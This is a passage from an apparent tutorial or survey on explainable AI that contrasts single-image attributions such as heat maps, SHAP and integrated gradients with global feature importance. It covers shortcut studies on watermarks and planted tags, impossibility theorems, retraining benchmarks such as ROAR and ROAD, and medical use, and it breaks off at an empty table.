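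A second test used photographs of actions in typical surroundings, such as climbing on rock walls. The researchers compared a network trained only on these photographs with one also trained on photographs of the actions in other places. The second network gave more weight to the person in all three classes they plotted, and generally less to the surroundings. But the person was the most influential segment in only one of the six plots, so the wider training reduced the dependence on surroundings without removing it.

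### From a ranking to a single image

The reverse inference is weaker because a global ranking doesn't show which features a particular image contains. Measured by accuracy, the fur filter is the more important of the two, but in a photograph of a tagged cat, the fur pattern contributes nothing (against the zero baseline) and the tag contributes 4.

A mean absolute value limits how many images can have a large attribution. If the mean is *M*, at most a fraction *M*/*t* of the images can have an attribution of size *t* or more. For the tag, the mean from the zero baseline is 0.8, so at most 20% of the photographs can have a contribution of 4, and exactly 20% do. If the mean is zero, the attribution is zero in every image. A change in accuracy sets no such limit, because gains and losses cancel. For example, shuffling the tag leaves accuracy at 90% on average but changes 16 labels.

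There is little direct evidence on how well global scores predict effects in single inputs. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model that is a transformer, not a convolutional network. They split its internal responses into 32,768 features, only a few of which are active in any one sentence. They trained a linear classifier on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and calculated SHAP values for the classifier. For 100 sentences, they zeroed features in the language model and measured how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The table shows how well two scores predicted these changes: the feature's SHAP value in that sentence and the mean of its signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences.

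| Average rank correlation with the measured effect | SHAP in that sentence | Mean SHAP over 2,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Size of effect, all features tested | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| Size of effect, active features only | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Direction of effect, active features only | 0.14 | −0.31 |

The global score predicted effect sizes badly when the test included inactive features, which have no effect when zeroed. Among active features, it did about as well as the local score, and better when a small neural network replaced the linear classifier (0.37 compared with 0.08). So its main weakness in predicting size was that it didn't account for which features were present in a sentence.

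The signed mean's failure to predict direction is not very surprising. For a linear classifier, a feature's signed mean is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average in the 2,000 sentences and its average in the 100 background sentences. If the two samples were large and similar, this difference would approach zero for every feature, as it does for both filters in the 100 photographs. The sign of the mean then depends largely on which sentences ended up in the background. A feature's weight is a more sensible global guide to direction. In a separate test on 116 features, where Xie and Al-Moubayed increased features instead of zeroing them, the weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect, compared with −0.05 for the signed means.

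## Whether a heat map shows what a network relies on

People usually want a heat map of one photograph to tell them how the network behaves in general. If the map highlights a watermark, they tend to conclude that the network relies on watermarks. The best-known example supporting this conclusion is a set of horse pictures that Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined with LRP in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019).

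The pictures belong to PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. About a fifth of the horse pictures have a copyright tag at the bottom, often in the left corner, which had gone unnoticed even though the collection had been a benchmark for years. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a convolutional network, trained on ImageNet and then on PASCAL photographs, with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises the statistics of small image patches and applies a weighted sum. The two were about equally good at picking out horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

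For a picture of a horse and rider with a tag, the Fisher vector classifier's heat map was brightest at the tag, while the network's was brightest at the horse and rider. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output and heat map barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car "horse".

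The most famous heat map of a shortcut doesn't come from a convolutional network, and the convolutional network in the same study ignored the tag. Retellings often omit such details. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a classifier that identified horses almost perfectly because of the tags, but four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. The same paper recounts the origin of the term "Clever Hans", the name of a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic until Pfungst showed that it failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer. Pfungst changed the situation and watched the result, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they edited the pictures.

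### The inference in steps

Other papers have drawn the same kind of conclusion from the map alone. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) claims that, in the extreme case, explaining a single test image is enough to detect a classifier's misbehaviour. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on the PASCAL photographs and applied a version of LRP that gives each pixel a range of relevance values. The watermark on a horse picture had high relevance even at the low end of the range, and the paper took this as confirmation that the network had learned the shortcut.

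The reasoning has five steps:

1. The map marks the watermark in a photograph.
2. What the map marks contributed to the network's output for that photograph.
3. A watermark that contributed in this photograph contributes in the same way in others.
4. If a feature contributes in many photographs, the network's accuracy depends on it.
5. Therefore the network relies on the watermark.

Anyone can check step 1 by looking at the map. Each of the next three steps can fail on its own.

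### Watermarks with and without information

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether a bright watermark in a heat map distinguishes networks that use it as a shortcut from networks that don't. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog pictures. In the class-linked version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, a pale, translucent logo near the top. In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it carried no information about the species. The third version had no watermarks. For each version, they trained small convolutional networks on five random splits of the data, with five starting points per split.

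They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on class-linked | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

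The class-linked networks' scores fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the species, so they had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. The balanced networks scored about the same on all three test sets. If a heat map shows what a network relies on, the watermark should be much brighter in the class-linked networks' heat maps than in the balanced networks' heat maps.

Clark and colleagues measured brightness by the ratio

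RIW = average |attribution| of the watermark's pixels / average |attribution| of all pixels in the image

A ratio of 1 means the watermark gets no more than its share. They used integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, a technique from Zeiler and Fergus for tracing a network's responses back to the pixels. They tested every network on the same pictures with and without the watermark.

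With all five methods, the ratio was around 1 for test pictures without the watermark and around 2 for those with it, regardless of how the networks had been trained. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been class-linked or balanced in training explained only 2% or 3%. The class-linked networks had slightly higher ratios than the balanced ones, but the networks trained without watermarks had the highest ratios.

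The 3% somewhat understates the difference that training makes, because the calculation includes the test pictures without a watermark, where the training versions give almost identical results. The percentage would probably be higher for watermarked pictures alone. Even for those pictures, though, Clark and colleagues found almost the same distribution of ratios for the class-linked and balanced networks, except with one version of LRP.

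An edge-detection filter and the raw pixel values, neither of which depends on the network, also gave a higher ratio when the watermark was present. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect salience, meaning how much a structure stands out in the picture.

A second study used 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of entire images in half of each class. This was a less simple case than training on mostly darker animals and lighter vehicles, but the networks' AUROC still fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class. Every method except deconvolution assigned more importance to the lightness channel in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, whether or not the networks had learned to use lightness.

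### The same pictures with inverted colours

To find out which aspect of the watermark the methods responded to, Clark and colleagues reversed the stored colour values, so that 1 was the darkest and 0 the brightest. The pictures contain the same information either way, and networks trained on the reversed values performed about as well as before.

The heat maps changed a great deal. With SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermarked area now got a lower ratio with the watermark than without it. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for the class-linked and balanced networks, but no visible change for networks trained without watermarks. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP mostly still gave the watermark a higher ratio.

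The baseline probably explains most of the reversal. The SHAP method compared each picture with an input of all zeros, as integrated gradients usually does, and basic LRP behaves much like gradient times input. Under the usual coding, zero is black, so a pale watermark is far from the baseline and its attributions tend to be large. Under the reversed coding, zero is white, so the watermark is close to the baseline. Both maps can be correct, because one shows contributions relative to black and the other shows contributions relative to white. But whether a network appears to have learned a shortcut shouldn't depend on how a file stores white.

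### Contributions from uninformative features

Defenders of heat maps can reply that the watermark may have contributed to the output in all these networks. A feature can contribute without being informative, as the tag in the two-filter network shows. A balanced network may even need the watermark's pixels to classify well.

Suppose a network uses only two pixels. Without a watermark, pixel 1 is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats, and pixel 2 is 0. A watermark adds 1 to both. The score is pixel 1 minus pixel 2 minus 0.5, and a positive score means "dog".

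| Image | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog without a watermark | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dog with a watermark | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cat without a watermark | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Cat with a watermark | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

If half of the dogs and half of the cats have watermarks, pixel 2 carries no information about the species by itself, but the network still needs it to cancel the watermark's effect on pixel 1. Setting pixel 2 to zero would make the network classify every cat with a watermark as a dog, cutting accuracy from 100% to 75%. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor because it suppresses irrelevant variation in another feature.

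Clark and colleagues cite earlier work by Wilming and others, in which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the correct label. Pixel 2 has no such association. This condition makes sense for screening data for shortcuts or biological markers, but it is too strict for describing what this network relies on, since the network loses 25 points without pixel 2.

Suppression can't explain the whole result, because nothing in the training of networks without watermarks would have taught them to cancel watermarks, yet their heat maps still gave watermarks the most importance. These networks' AUROC was 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.85 on pictures with class-linked watermarks, so some of the attribution may reflect a real effect on the output. If so, the maps accurately described contributions, and step 2 holds. But a bright watermark still doesn't show that a network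 learned a shortcut, because the watermark is bright whether the network learned to exploit it, learned to cancel it or was trained without it.

The two-pixel network also shows a weakness in the experiment. For a cat with a watermark, pixel 1 contributes 1 and pixel 2 contributes −1, relative to zero. These contributions cancel, so the score is −0.5 with or without the watermark. But Clark and colleagues took absolute values before averaging, so both pixels would count as 1 and the watermark would look bright. In a network that uses the watermark as a shortcut, the contributions should mostly add up rather than cancel. A signed total over the watermark might therefore have separated the class-linked networks from the balanced ones.

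Dividing by the image's average also discards the scale of the values. If the watermark gets 4 out of a total of 8 in one map and 0.04 out of 0.08 in another, the ratio is the same. The experiment is therefore a fair test of judging reliance by how bright a region looks, as many people do, but a weaker test of judging it by the numbers behind the maps.

It also covers only one simple network design for each study and five methods with default settings. Two of the five are versions of LRP, and none is Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or occlusion. Occlusion might have done better because it directly measures the effect of covering the watermark.

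### Pasted objects and planted tags

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, tested Grad-CAM. Their benchmark, BAM, consists of 100,000 images made by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. It pairs each of ten kinds of object with each of ten kinds of scene, with the same number of images for every pair. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene.

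Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy to chance but raised the scene network's from 94.0% to 95.5%. Yang and Kim therefore knew, without relying on any heat map, that objects mattered more to the object network than to the scene network. They then compared how much attribution each network's maps gave to the object's region. Among the heat-map methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the networks. TCAV, which scores concepts instead of pixels, did slightly better.

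They also varied how strongly an object indicated a scene. When dogs appeared in every bamboo forest and in no other scene, removing them cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten kinds of scene, removing them cut it only from 95% to 93%. With Grad-CAM and TCAV, the average attribution to the dog closely followed these drops. With guided backpropagation, which is similar to deconvolution, the dog's edges stayed visible in the map even when the dog mattered little.

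This is more encouraging for heat maps than Clark and colleagues' results, but it comes from averages over many images and comparisons between networks, which someone with one map of one network doesn't have. In another of Yang and Kim's tests, a program adjusted a dog-shaped patch until adding it to a scene barely changed the network's output. In over 80% of images, most methods, including integrated gradients, still gave the patch much more attribution than the scenery it replaced. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did so far less often. Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions, so contributions that cancelled out within the patch could explain some of these apparent errors.

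Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. One was a hospital tag, which they added to the hand X-rays of children before puberty. To verify that a network used the tag, they calculated a spurious score:

spurious score = share of images that change to the tag's class when the tag is added

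The score covers only images that have no tag and that the network initially puts in another class. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as using a shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every planted shortcut. For the two-filter network, the test images are the 40 cats without tags. Adding a tag makes the network classify all of them as dogs, so the score is 1.

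They then gave images with the tag to both kinds of network and compared each heat map with an ideal map that marked only the tag. They measured visual similarity on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated photographs score below 0.005.

| Similarity to a map of the tag alone | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, normal network | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
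| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the hand X-rays, the maps matched the tag more closely when the network used it. On the dog photographs, the match was about the same whether or not the network used the tag, and the plain gradient marked the tag more clearly for the normal network. Someone looking at one of these maps could not tell how closely a map would match the tag if the network ignored the tag.

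In 2023, Casper and colleagues used trojans for the same purpose. A trojan is a planted weakness that makes a network give a particular wrong label whenever a certain trigger appears in the image. They applied 16 attribution methods to images with triggers and measured the average difference between each heat map and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually did better than a simple edge detector. But all except one, a simple method from Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 paper, almost always did worse than a blank map of zeros.

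A heat map can have a higher error than a blank map and still show the trigger clearly. If the trigger covers 5% of the image, a blank map has an average error of 0.05. A map with the full value of 1 on the trigger and 0.06 everywhere else has an error of 0.057, although anyone looking at it would spot the trigger at once. But a map that marked a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else would have a lower error than the blank one, so the methods that did worse must have put a good deal of attribution outside the trigger. As with the tags, a person who didn't already know about the trigger would have to guess which of the marked regions mattered.

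### Shortcuts that nobody has thought of

Someone checking a network often doesn't know what shortcut to look for, and may only have images without it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing maps of such images from networks with and without a shortcut. For the tag, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 with three of the four methods and higher with guided backpropagation. The maps differed, but nothing in a map of an untagged hand suggests a tag. The methods also worked poorly on a blurred background, even when the experimenters knew about it, because blur has no distinctive outline to highlight.

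Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For networks with a shortcut, the median was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The maps made people somewhat more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the network. The only group that did reject it had received both a warning and TCAV scores, and its median was 2.

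*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from networks with and without the shortcut. This is useful for evaluating methods, but a hospital with one suspect network usually doesn't have a clean one to compare it with.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found an unknown shortcut in their convolutional network. The network needed square images, so a program had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their borders. In aeroplane photographs, this mostly produced plain blue areas, which the network had learned to use. The researchers missed this when they inspected heat maps of all 20 classes by eye. They began to suspect it when a program sorted the aeroplane maps into clusters, and they confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

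### One attribution, many possible networks

Even a method that divides up the output perfectly may not provide enough information for step 3. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear means that if the network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution that its function would get alone.

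In the simplest case, a network's score depends on only one feature, here the contrast of a watermark, which is 1 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. The table shows three possible networks.

| Network | Score at contrast 0 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 1 | Effect of slightly more contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | none |
| B | 0 | 2 | 4 | score rises |
| C | 0 | 6 | 4 | score falls |

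Complete attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline, so the watermark gets 4 in all three. A person who knows only the attribution can't tell whether a slightly stronger watermark would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

The theorem extends this to any number of features. A user wants to decide, from the attribution alone, between two possible ways in which the output could respond when a feature changes within a certain range. For example, the output may stay constant or it may change. For any rule the user adopts,

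(rate of correct answers if the output changes) + (rate of correct answers if it stays constant) ≤ 1

Both rates are for the worst-case network of each kind. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, so no rule has a better guarantee. The proof shows that, for any response within the range and any attribution, some network has both. The network's output between the range and the baseline can take whatever values produce that attribution.

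The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, with some of the baseline outside the range in question. It also assumes that the set of possible networks is rich enough to combine any response inside the range with a function made of straight pieces outside it. Ordinary networks that set negative responses to zero can do this if they are large enough.

The theorem doesn't apply in several cases. If the network is known to be a weighted sum, most methods recover its weights. The gradient correctly identifies the effect of a sufficiently small change. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that aren't complete, such as Grad-CAM, though this doesn't prove that they work. It also doesn't cover the effect of changing the watermark all the way to the baseline, because the baseline lies inside the range. In the table, the attribution of 4 is exactly how much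 each network's output would fall without the watermark. With several features, the attribution can differ from this drop for other reasons. For the product *x*₁*x*₂, integrated gradients gives each feature ½, although removing either one lowers the product by 1.

The proof constructs awkward networks that training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of several datasets. They tested whether attributions predicted the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing. The gradient and other local methods could do better on simple tables, but on images every method tested was about as bad as guessing. The image tests changed single pixels, whose effects are tiny and erratic, so they don't show how well the combined attribution of a whole watermark would predict the effect of changing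 the watermark.

### From contribution to accuracy

Step 4 can fail even when the earlier steps hold. In the two-filter network, a tag contributes the same amount to the score of every tagged photograph, so step 3 holds exactly. But the network is more accurate without the tag filter.

The conclusion in step 5 also fails under some measures of reliance, but not under others. The network can be accurate without tags, but its outputs depend on them, so someone worried about tags changing labels would be right to act on the heat map in this case.

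### Tests that would support the inference

The missing evidence comes from changing the watermark and running the network again. Step 2 can be tested by removing the watermark from the photograph and measuring the change in score. Step 3 requires repeating this with many photographs, and also adding the watermark to photographs that lack it. Step 4 requires measuring accuracy on a specified set of photographs before and after the change. Lapuschkin and colleagues' edits to the horse and car pictures are convincing for those pictures, and the spurious score extends the same test to a whole dataset.

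Testing whether a network relies on a feature requires both removing the feature and adding it. In the two-filter network, removing the tag from a tagged dog leaves the label unchanged, but adding a tag to a cat changes the label. A test that only removed tags from dogs and counted labels would miss the network's reliance on the tag.

The editing itself could also change the output. Painting over a watermark leaves an unnatural patch, and adding one hides part of the picture. Clark and colleagues avoided the unnatural patch by adding watermarks to clean pictures and keeping an unmarked copy of each. To check whether hiding part of the picture matters, one can add a different mark of the same size and brightness and see whether it has the same effect. If only the original watermark shifts the output towards one class, a general disturbance to the picture is an unlikely explanation.

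The most revealing test for a suspected shortcut is to break its link with the class while leaving it in the pictures. When Clark and colleagues tested the class-linked networks on pictures without watermarks, AUROC fell by 0.06. It fell by 0.13 on balanced pictures, where half of the cats and half of the dogs had the watermark. Removing the watermark only took away a helpful clue, but in many of the balanced pictures the clue was wrong.

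## How the two are confused in research and practice

People who infer from one heat map that a network relies on a shortcut are treating an attribution as an importance score. People also confuse the two in their terminology, in the rankings they take from software, in tests of attribution methods and in arguments for trusting medical models.

### One word for two measurements

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) state in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* that they use "feature importances" and "attributions" interchangeably. The subtitle calls the paper a robustness analysis of feature importances, but they test whether the explanation of a single prediction stays similar when the input changes slightly. A reader could mistake this for a test of whether a feature ranking for a whole dataset is reliable. That depends on other things, such as whether a second training run or a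 new sample of images would produce the same order. The paper explains that its methods are local, but the title doesn't make this clear.

Google Cloud's documentation page *Feature attributions for classification and regression* calls global feature importance "model feature attributions" and expresses it as a percentage for each feature. The page also describes feature attributions as specific to individual predictions, which can't be true of the global percentages.

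The page also suggests removing less important features to make a model more efficient. This can remove the wrong features if the percentages come from averaged attributions. In the two-filter network, mean absolute SHAP ranks the fur pattern below the tag, so following this advice would remove the fur filter and keep the tag filter, even though the tag filter lowers accuracy.

Many authors deliberately use "importance" for both notions and add "local" or "global" to distinguish them. *Importance Values*, documentation for the model-explanation package interpret-community, gives an example of each. The local question is why a model predicted an 80% chance of breast cancer for a patient called Mary, and the global question is which features matter most overall in predicting a high risk. This usage is harmless as long as each number is labelled local or global.

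The term "global" is still ambiguous. Ancona and colleagues use it for contributions within a single input, and even in its usual sense it doesn't specify what the score measures. In interpret-community, the same command returns global values for explainers that shuffle features and for those that don't. The shuffling explainer requires the correct labels, so it can measure a loss of accuracy, while a ranking made without labels can only describe changes in the output.

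### Rankings made from averaged attributions

The SHAP package for Python explains single predictions, but it also ranks features for a whole dataset by their mean absolute SHAP values. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten machine learning developers about how they used such tools. The interviews weren't designed to be about global rankings, yet all ten developers said they used mean absolute attributions as a global ranking somewhere in their work. They used these rankings to get an overall idea of what a model had learned, check that the top features looked sensible, choose features for closer study and describe the model to other people.

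Okeson and colleagues show that ranking features by mean absolute SHAP value can hide how much a feature's influence varies between people. Their model uses 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain ranks third, with a mean of 0.73, but it is among the three most influential features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours have a lower mean, 0.43, but are in the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranks eighth by the mean but second by the range of its SHAP values, because a few people have extreme losses.

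Seven of the developers then took part in a second study. They saw a model first with the usual ranking and then with three more: by the range of each feature's attributions, by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and by how often the feature was in the top three. Comparing the rankings made them less certain about what the model had learned, and one no longer knew which ranking to trust. But the comparison also gave them ideas for debugging. One developer noticed patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, probably because the values were missing or mistyped. Several worried that comparing rankings would take too long in practice.

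Ten interviews can't establish how common the habit is, especially since some invitations went to people who had written about these tools or helped build them. The models in the second study used tabular data, not images. Okeson and colleagues also recorded what the developers said about the models but didn't test whether the developers' conclusions became more accurate. Still, it was reasonable for the developers to become less certain, because they had previously seen only one ranking and the rankings disagreed.

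Adding more rankings doesn't solve the main problem, since all four summarise how far a feature moves the output. For the SHAP values of the two-filter network, the tag ranks first by the mean and by both ranges (4 for the tag and 2 for the fur pattern). The fur pattern has the larger value in 80 photographs, and the tag in 20. We can't tell from any of these statistics that the network would be more accurate without the tag filter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that even a feature with a mean of zero can affect the output.

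Google Cloud also advises users to aggregate attributions over a dataset to understand a model's approximate behaviour. This advice is sound only for learning what affects the model's output.

### Testing attributions by retraining

Nobody knows the correct heat map for an ordinary photograph, so researchers who compare attribution methods need an indirect test. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed one called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

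1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the pixels with the highest scores with the average colour. Repeat this for different amounts, from 10% to 90% of the pixels.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure the new networks' accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy counts as a better score for the attribution method.

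The method includes retraining because altered images look unlike anything the original network has seen. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on such images reached 63.5%, so most of the drop came from the images' unfamiliar appearance rather than from lost information.

They also tried the reverse, keeping only the highest-scoring pixels, in which case higher accuracy is better. The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy on ImageNet.

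| How pixels were ranked | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 53.4% |

The middle column shows Hooker and colleagues' main result. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking, while VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, did far better. The last column nearly reverses the order, with VarGrad at the bottom. Hooker and colleagues give the keeping test less weight because it separates the methods less clearly.

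ROAR scores an attribution method by removing the pixels it ranks highest and measuring the accuracy of new networks trained on the altered images. That accuracy depends on how much information about the label remains in the images, so the score measures how informative the removed pixels were, given the pixels that remain. An attribution, however, is meant to show what contributed to one output of the original network.

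In the two-filter network, this difference can make a faulty attribution score better than a correct one. Suppose we remove from each of the 100 photographs the feature with the largest contribution. Under a correct attribution, this is the tag wherever there is one and the fur pattern on the dogs without tags. The ten tagged dogs still have their fur pattern, while the other 90 photographs, 40 of dogs and 50 of cats, have neither feature. A retrained network can recognise the ten dogs and call everything else a cat, for an accuracy of 60%.

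Suppose a faulty method always marks the fur pattern, whatever the network does. Removing the fur pattern leaves only the tags, which are equally common on dogs and cats, so a retrained network gets 50% accuracy. The faulty method gets the better ROAR score because the fur pattern is the informative feature, even though the tag contributed more to the scores of the tagged dogs.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, excluded ROAR from their comparison because, they argue, a retrained network can use different parts of the image, so ROAR can only assess attributions that describe the data. Other papers don't make this distinction. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), a steeper fall in accuracy suggests that a method has more accurately found the features the model relies on. Anyone who chooses a method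 on that basis may get one that finds informative regions but misrepresents the network.

### The defence of ROAR and later corrections

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different network from the one they explain. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the original network didn't use those pixels or other pixels carry the same information. They remove pixels in stages because such redundancy should show up as a sudden drop in accuracy once all the pixels carrying that information are gone.

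One experiment used artificial data with 16 features, of which four were informative. One ranking deliberately put the informative features last. When features were removed in ranked order without retraining the model, accuracy fell early, so this worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

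The test supports retraining as a way to find informative features, but it doesn't establish that a large drop in accuracy is evidence about the original network. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs. The retrained network's accuracy was 71% when they removed random pixels and 28% when they removed one random rectangle of the same total area. Neither choice used any information about a network, so the rectangle caused the larger drop only because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information.

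Song and colleagues then blurred the heat maps from several attribution methods. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own maps raised their score to Grad-CAM's level. This bias toward blurry maps may also explain part of VarGrad's success, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad tended to remove whole objects while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels. Song and colleagues recommend that researchers keep using ROAR but report how smooth the maps are alongside the scores.

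The shape of the removed area can distort the results in the other direction. If a map marks a horse precisely, ROAR removes the horse but leaves a horse-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognise. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network only on the patterns of pixels removed from CIFAR-10 images, without the images' colours. It reached almost 80% accuracy with one attribution method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

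Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD, fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the missing pixels harder to detect. The methods then ranked similarly with and without retraining (the rank correlation was 0.84 when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first). Rong and colleagues therefore skip the retraining, which cuts computing time by about 99% and lets them test the original network. But ROAD is still biased towards smooth maps. Blurring the maps improved their ROAD scores in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

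*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) found another reason why common methods do poorly on ROAR. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with strongly negative scores stay in the image. A pixel that counts against one class can still be informative about the label, and the new network can learn to use it. Hooker and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they squared the scores before ranking, the common methods went from worse than random to slightly better than random.

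Cai and colleagues propose keeping the pixels with the highest scores and retraining only the network's last layer, so that the rest of the original network stays in use. In three small experiments, integrated gradients did better than the gradient and SmoothGrad. They had expected this from theory and count it in favour of their test, so it is weak independent evidence for integrated gradients. The test can contradict their expectations, though, since integrated gradients did about as badly as a random ranking on a transformer trained on ImageNet. The new last layer could also still learn from the shape that the kept pixels form.

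Tests without retraining don't identify a single best method either. Gevaert and colleagues applied 14 attribution methods to eight image datasets and scored them with a range of such tests. Most of the tests correlated only weakly with each other, and the results depended on the dataset. For example, DeepSHAP, which approximates SHAP values for deep networks, usually outperformed the less compute-intensive DeepLIFT on ImageNet photographs but did worse on most handwritten digits. A good average score on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method's heat map for a particular photograph is right.

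### Heat maps as evidence for a medical model

Vascotto and colleagues illustrate the value of explanations with healthcare, where doctors who understand how a model reached a prediction can better judge whether the diagnosis is correct and gain confidence in the system. Gevaert and colleagues write that medical practitioners want to see the most important regions of an X-ray or similar image, to build trust in the model and to notice when it might be wrong.

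A heat map can help a doctor notice a possible mistake. If the map for one patient's chest X-ray highlights a printed marker instead of the lungs, the doctor has a reason to check that diagnosis. But a few sensible maps are poor evidence that the model can be trusted for every patient it will be used on.

One reason is that a small sample easily misses a problem. Suppose a marking on 5% of a hospital's scans can change the network's diagnosis. Someone who looks at ten random scans has a 60% chance of seeing none with the marking (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). They would need to look at 59 scans to bring that chance below 5%. If the developers pick the clearest attribution maps to show, looking at more may not help.

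The calculation also assumes that a map reveals the problem whenever the marking is present. Experiments by Adebayo and colleagues and by Clark and colleagues give good reason to doubt this.

Suppose a hospital has five maps from a pneumonia detector, and all of them highlight the lungs. To find out whether the detector is sound, the hospital would need to measure its accuracy on scans from hospitals and machines that weren't part of the training data, with separate results for different groups of patients. It could also add suspicious markings to scans and count how many diagnoses change, or cover the lungs in every scan. If the detector still recognises many of the pneumonia cases with the lungs covered, it must be using something outside them.

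The maps would still be useful for suggesting which markings or regions to test. Google Cloud similarly warns in its documentation that users can't determine from attributions alone whether a model is fair, unbiased or of sound quality.

### Choosing a measure and reporting it

The table matches common questions to measures, with the answers for the two-filter network and its original 100 photographs.

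| Question | Measure | Two-filter network |
|---|---|---|
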